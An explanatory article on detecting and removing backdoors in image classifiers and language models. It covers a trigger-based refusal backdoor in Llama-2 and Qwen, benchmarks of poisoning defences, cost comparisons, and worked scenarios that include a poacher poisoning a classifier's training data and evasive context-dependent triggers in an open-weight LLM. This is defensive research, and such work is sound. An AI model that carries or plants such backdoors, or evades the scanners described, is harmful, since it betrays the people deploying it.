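The problem is worse for language models, whose failures can be worded in many ways. In one experiment, a planted backdoor made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The experiment tested two ways to remove it. The first switches off attention heads (the components that move information between words) that contribute strongly to the backdoor. The second subtracts a "backdoor vector" from the activations of one layer.

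The usual attack success rate (ASR) counts only replies that use the exact sentence. Switching off 32 attention heads in Llama-2 reduced this rate from almost 100% to 65%, but 58 of the 256 replies merely replaced "I am sorry" with a variation on "We are sorry". When another language model sorted the replies into good, strange, wrong and refused, it classed about 99% as refused.

Subtracting the vector seemed to work much better. At layer 20 of Llama-2, the ASR fell below 5%, but 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that." A more informative score compares the share of good replies with the share expected from the same model without the trigger:

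behavioural ASR = 1 − (good replies after removal / good replies expected)

At the best layer, Llama-2 gave good replies to 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the behavioural ASR was still 54%. For Qwen it was 72%, although by the ordinary ASR the method appeared to have removed three-quarters of the backdoor. Selecting a layer by ordinary ASR also led to the wrong choice. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 of Llama-2 gave about ten times as many good replies as subtracting it at layer 20.

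Switching off only two heads also made Qwen's replies to ordinary prompts worse, before the method had much effect on the backdoor. These results cover one fixed refusal in two fairly small models. The sorting of replies was reliable, however. In a check of 280, the language model was right 95.4% of the time and the human checker 96.1%.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses a scoring rule that avoids this mistake. It counts any refusal without a valid reason as a successful attack and defines clean accuracy as the share of replies that properly follow the instruction. The test has 218 instructions covering 29 skills, so a model can't score well just by avoiding one sentence.

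### How researchers test their own defences

Published results often lack these checks. *SoK* found that about 73% of the defences in the 183 papers it covered relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for their tests, and about 20% used the full ImageNet. Only 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. About 5% reported how long the defence took to run, and most didn't discuss how it affected a clean model.

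The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. The 2,798 that succeeded took over 170 days of computing. They tested 15 defences against five attacks on three image datasets. The table shows averages for five of the defences on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | ASR, 1% poisoned | ASR, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 73.9% | 98.7% |
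| NAD | 68.3% | 33.2% | 25.0% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 24.6% | 26.2% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 22.7% | 68.3% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 0.1% | 23.1% |

AIBD had the lowest ASR at 1% poisoning, but its models were almost always wrong. BadExpert preserved accuracy but left most attacks working. The ranking was completely different on ImageNet, where Metasift, which acts before training, was the only defence that combined an ASR of 1% or less with good accuracy (between 66% and 80%). Most of the others left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on another.

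The attack success rate also varied widely across ten runs of the same attack for more than half of the defences. In a separate test of detectors, *Neural Cleanse* and two others generally found simple patches but missed an attack that used correctly labelled images.

The comparison may understate how well some defences work, because the researchers used each one's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved the results. An engineer who tunes a defence for a single task should also let the simulated attacker tune the attack.

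### Costs and guarantees side by side

The next table gives the computation each method needs as a multiple of one ordinary training run. The figures for trigger searches are scan times on ImageNet networks divided by the 170 minutes that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed to train one. They are rough because the networks and machines differed. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Method | Attacker it covers | Access and data needed | Computing cost | Accuracy lost | Guarantee |
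|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching every label (*Neural Cleanse*) | Anyone whose trigger is a small patch | Weights, some clean images | About 20 for 1,000 labels, about 20,000 for all pairs | None | Tests only |
| Searching promising labels (K-Arm) | As above, unless the attacker evades the screening | Weights, some clean images | About 0.02 | None | Tests only |
| Weight analysis | Anyone whose method resembles the examples | Weights, about 50 example models | About 50, then very little per model | None | Tests only |
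| Resistant training settings | Data poisoner | Control of training | 486–513, including ordinary tuning | 1.3–3.3 | Tests only |
| Voting on separate parts of the data | Data poisoner | Control of training | About 0.5 with 16 narrow networks, but slower answers | About 16 on CIFAR-10, 34 on small ImageNet photographs | Proof for a limited number of examples |
| Voting with added noise (RAB) | Data poisoner with a faint trigger | Control of training | Up to 1,000 | Up to 4 | Proof for a limited trigger size |
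| Merging suppliers' models | Suppliers with different backdoors | Weights of two models, preferably more; a few clean examples for switching | Almost none | 0–4 | Tests only |
| Cleaning (pivotal tuning) | Data poisoner | Weights, trusted data equal to 1–5% of the training set | Below 1 | Up to 2 | Tests only |
| Repeating the supplier's training | Supplier who edits the weights | Data, code and random numbers | 1 | None | Rules out edits, but not poisoned data |
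| Correcting answers (linear tasks) | Any attacker, including a malicious trainer | Queries and a very accurate model | No training, up to 12,800 queries per answer | Error within a chosen margin | Proof |

Methods that use more computing do not necessarily give stronger guarantees. Searching all pairs of labels takes by far the most computing and gives no guarantee, while voting can take less than a single training run. Methods that do come with a proof have lower accuracy or apply to a much narrower range of tasks. In Wang and Feizi's tests on small ImageNet photographs, even a vote of three networks lowered accuracy by 17 points, and the certificate for three votes covers at most one added photograph.

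### A small classifier trained on volunteers' photographs

Suppose a conservation group trains a classifier on 50,000 photographs from volunteers. The classifier sorts images into ten classes and alerts the rangers when it predicts "person." A poacher could submit doctored photographs that train the classifier to mistake anyone wearing a certain pattern for an antelope. The group trains the model itself with trusted code, so the poacher controls only some of the data. Assume the classifier behaves like the CIFAR-10 models and takes eight to ten minutes to train.

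The easiest defence is to limit how many photographs each account can contribute. With ordinary settings, three photographs are enough for an easy trigger, so a limit of ten would let one account plant a backdoor. A limit of two would force the poacher to use two accounts. Resistant settings raise the number of photographs needed to about 16, or eight accounts at two each, but reduce accuracy by about three points. The group should still allow a safety margin, because the trigger already works about half the time with that many photographs.

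An exhaustive search is worth the time here. With ten classes, it requires 10 optimisations for universal triggers and 90 for label-specific ones. *Neural Cleanse* took 14.6 seconds per label on a face-recognition network. At that rate, the search would take about 25 minutes, as long as two to three training runs. False alarms also take little effort to handle, because the search identifies the suspicious label. The group can inspect recent photographs with that label, remove any doubtful ones and train again. With 43 classes, the search would take about seven and a half hours, which may still be acceptable. With 1,000, the group should search only the promising labels.

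If its staff can supply 500 trusted photographs, the group should also clean the model with pivotal tuning, which worked well on CIFAR-10 with that much data. Cleaning, searching and resistant settings will probably work well together, because a backdoor planted with few photographs is easy to remove, and resistant settings force a poacher to use more, which makes the backdoor easier to detect. No experiment has tested all three together, so the group should test the combination by planting its own triggers.

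The contribution limit, cleaning and search together take less than an hour of computing, so the group should start with them. It can then spend four hours measuring how many poisoned photographs its current settings tolerate. The full search for better settings takes 65 to 86 hours on one GPU. This search makes sense if the group will retrain the classifier every month as new photographs arrive, because it can reuse the settings.

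Voting is harder to justify because Levine and Feizi's 50-model vote would lower the group's accuracy by about 16 points in exchange for a median certificate of nine added photographs. The group could instead keep its main classifier and use the vote as a second opinion, but the two would disagree on at least 16% of photographs because their accuracies differ by that much. A ranger can look at the eight or more disputed pictures if the camera takes 50 a day, but the group should do without the vote if it takes 50,000.

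### A language model that nobody can retrain

A software company downloads an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters to draft replies to customers and write code. The company has neither the original training data nor the computing power to train a replacement, and it can't tell whether an attacker poisoned the data or controlled the whole training process.

The company should load the weights into its own trusted copy of a standard architecture, which removes any backdoor in the design. It should also check that the weights file is the one the developer published. Neither step shows whether the weights themselves contain a backdoor.

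Searching for every possible trigger is infeasible, but scanning for fixed-output backdoors takes much less compute and is worth doing. BAIT and a Microsoft scanner both do this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean models. The company's model is within the tested range of 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

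Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. By the same calculation as for the stop signs, the true rate could be as high as 21%. At that rate, if one download in 100 had a backdoor of this kind, only about 4% of alarms would be correct. The scanner also tries to reconstruct the trigger, so the company can check an alarm by typing the trigger in and seeing how the model responds. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of such a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

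That reassurance doesn't extend to other backdoors. On six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. This gap matters most because the company plans to use the model for code.

Cleaning the model might narrow the gap. According to the same analysis, ordinary safety fine-tuning does not dependably remove backdoors, but targeted latent adversarial training did better in tests without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to avoid it. It requires some fine-tuning, but far less computing than training a new model. If the company can find two or more other fine-tuned versions of the same base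 model, it can also average their weights with the chosen model's. This weakens backdoors that only one version contains, but a backdoor in the base model would remain.

Whichever method it uses, the company should first test it on a copy of the model with a planted backdoor and count the useful replies. It should then scan the final version again, because fine-tuning and compression can activate a dormant backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantees don't help here, since nobody knows how to recover the answer to a customer's question from the answers to random questions.

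The company can also monitor the model in use. Linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, have detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99 and without identifying the trigger. But even a 1% false-alarm rate would send 100 of every 10,000 prompts to staff. Reese and colleagues recommend combining such monitoring with careful data sourcing, checks on the model's origin and input filters.

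For yes-or-no decisions such as refunds, the company could ask a second model from an unrelated developer and pay automatically only if both models approve. An attacker would then need a backdoor in both. Using a second model doubles the cost of every answer, and if each model is wrong 5% of the time, they could disagree on up to 10% of cases, which staff would have to settle.

The remaining risk depends on how the company uses the output. Drafting replies is a reasonable use if an employee reads each one before sending it. For code, the company should limit the model to a test environment and have a person review every change and run tests that the model did not write. It should not let the model change live systems unsupervised, because none of the available scans can rule out a backdoor that writes different insecure code each time.
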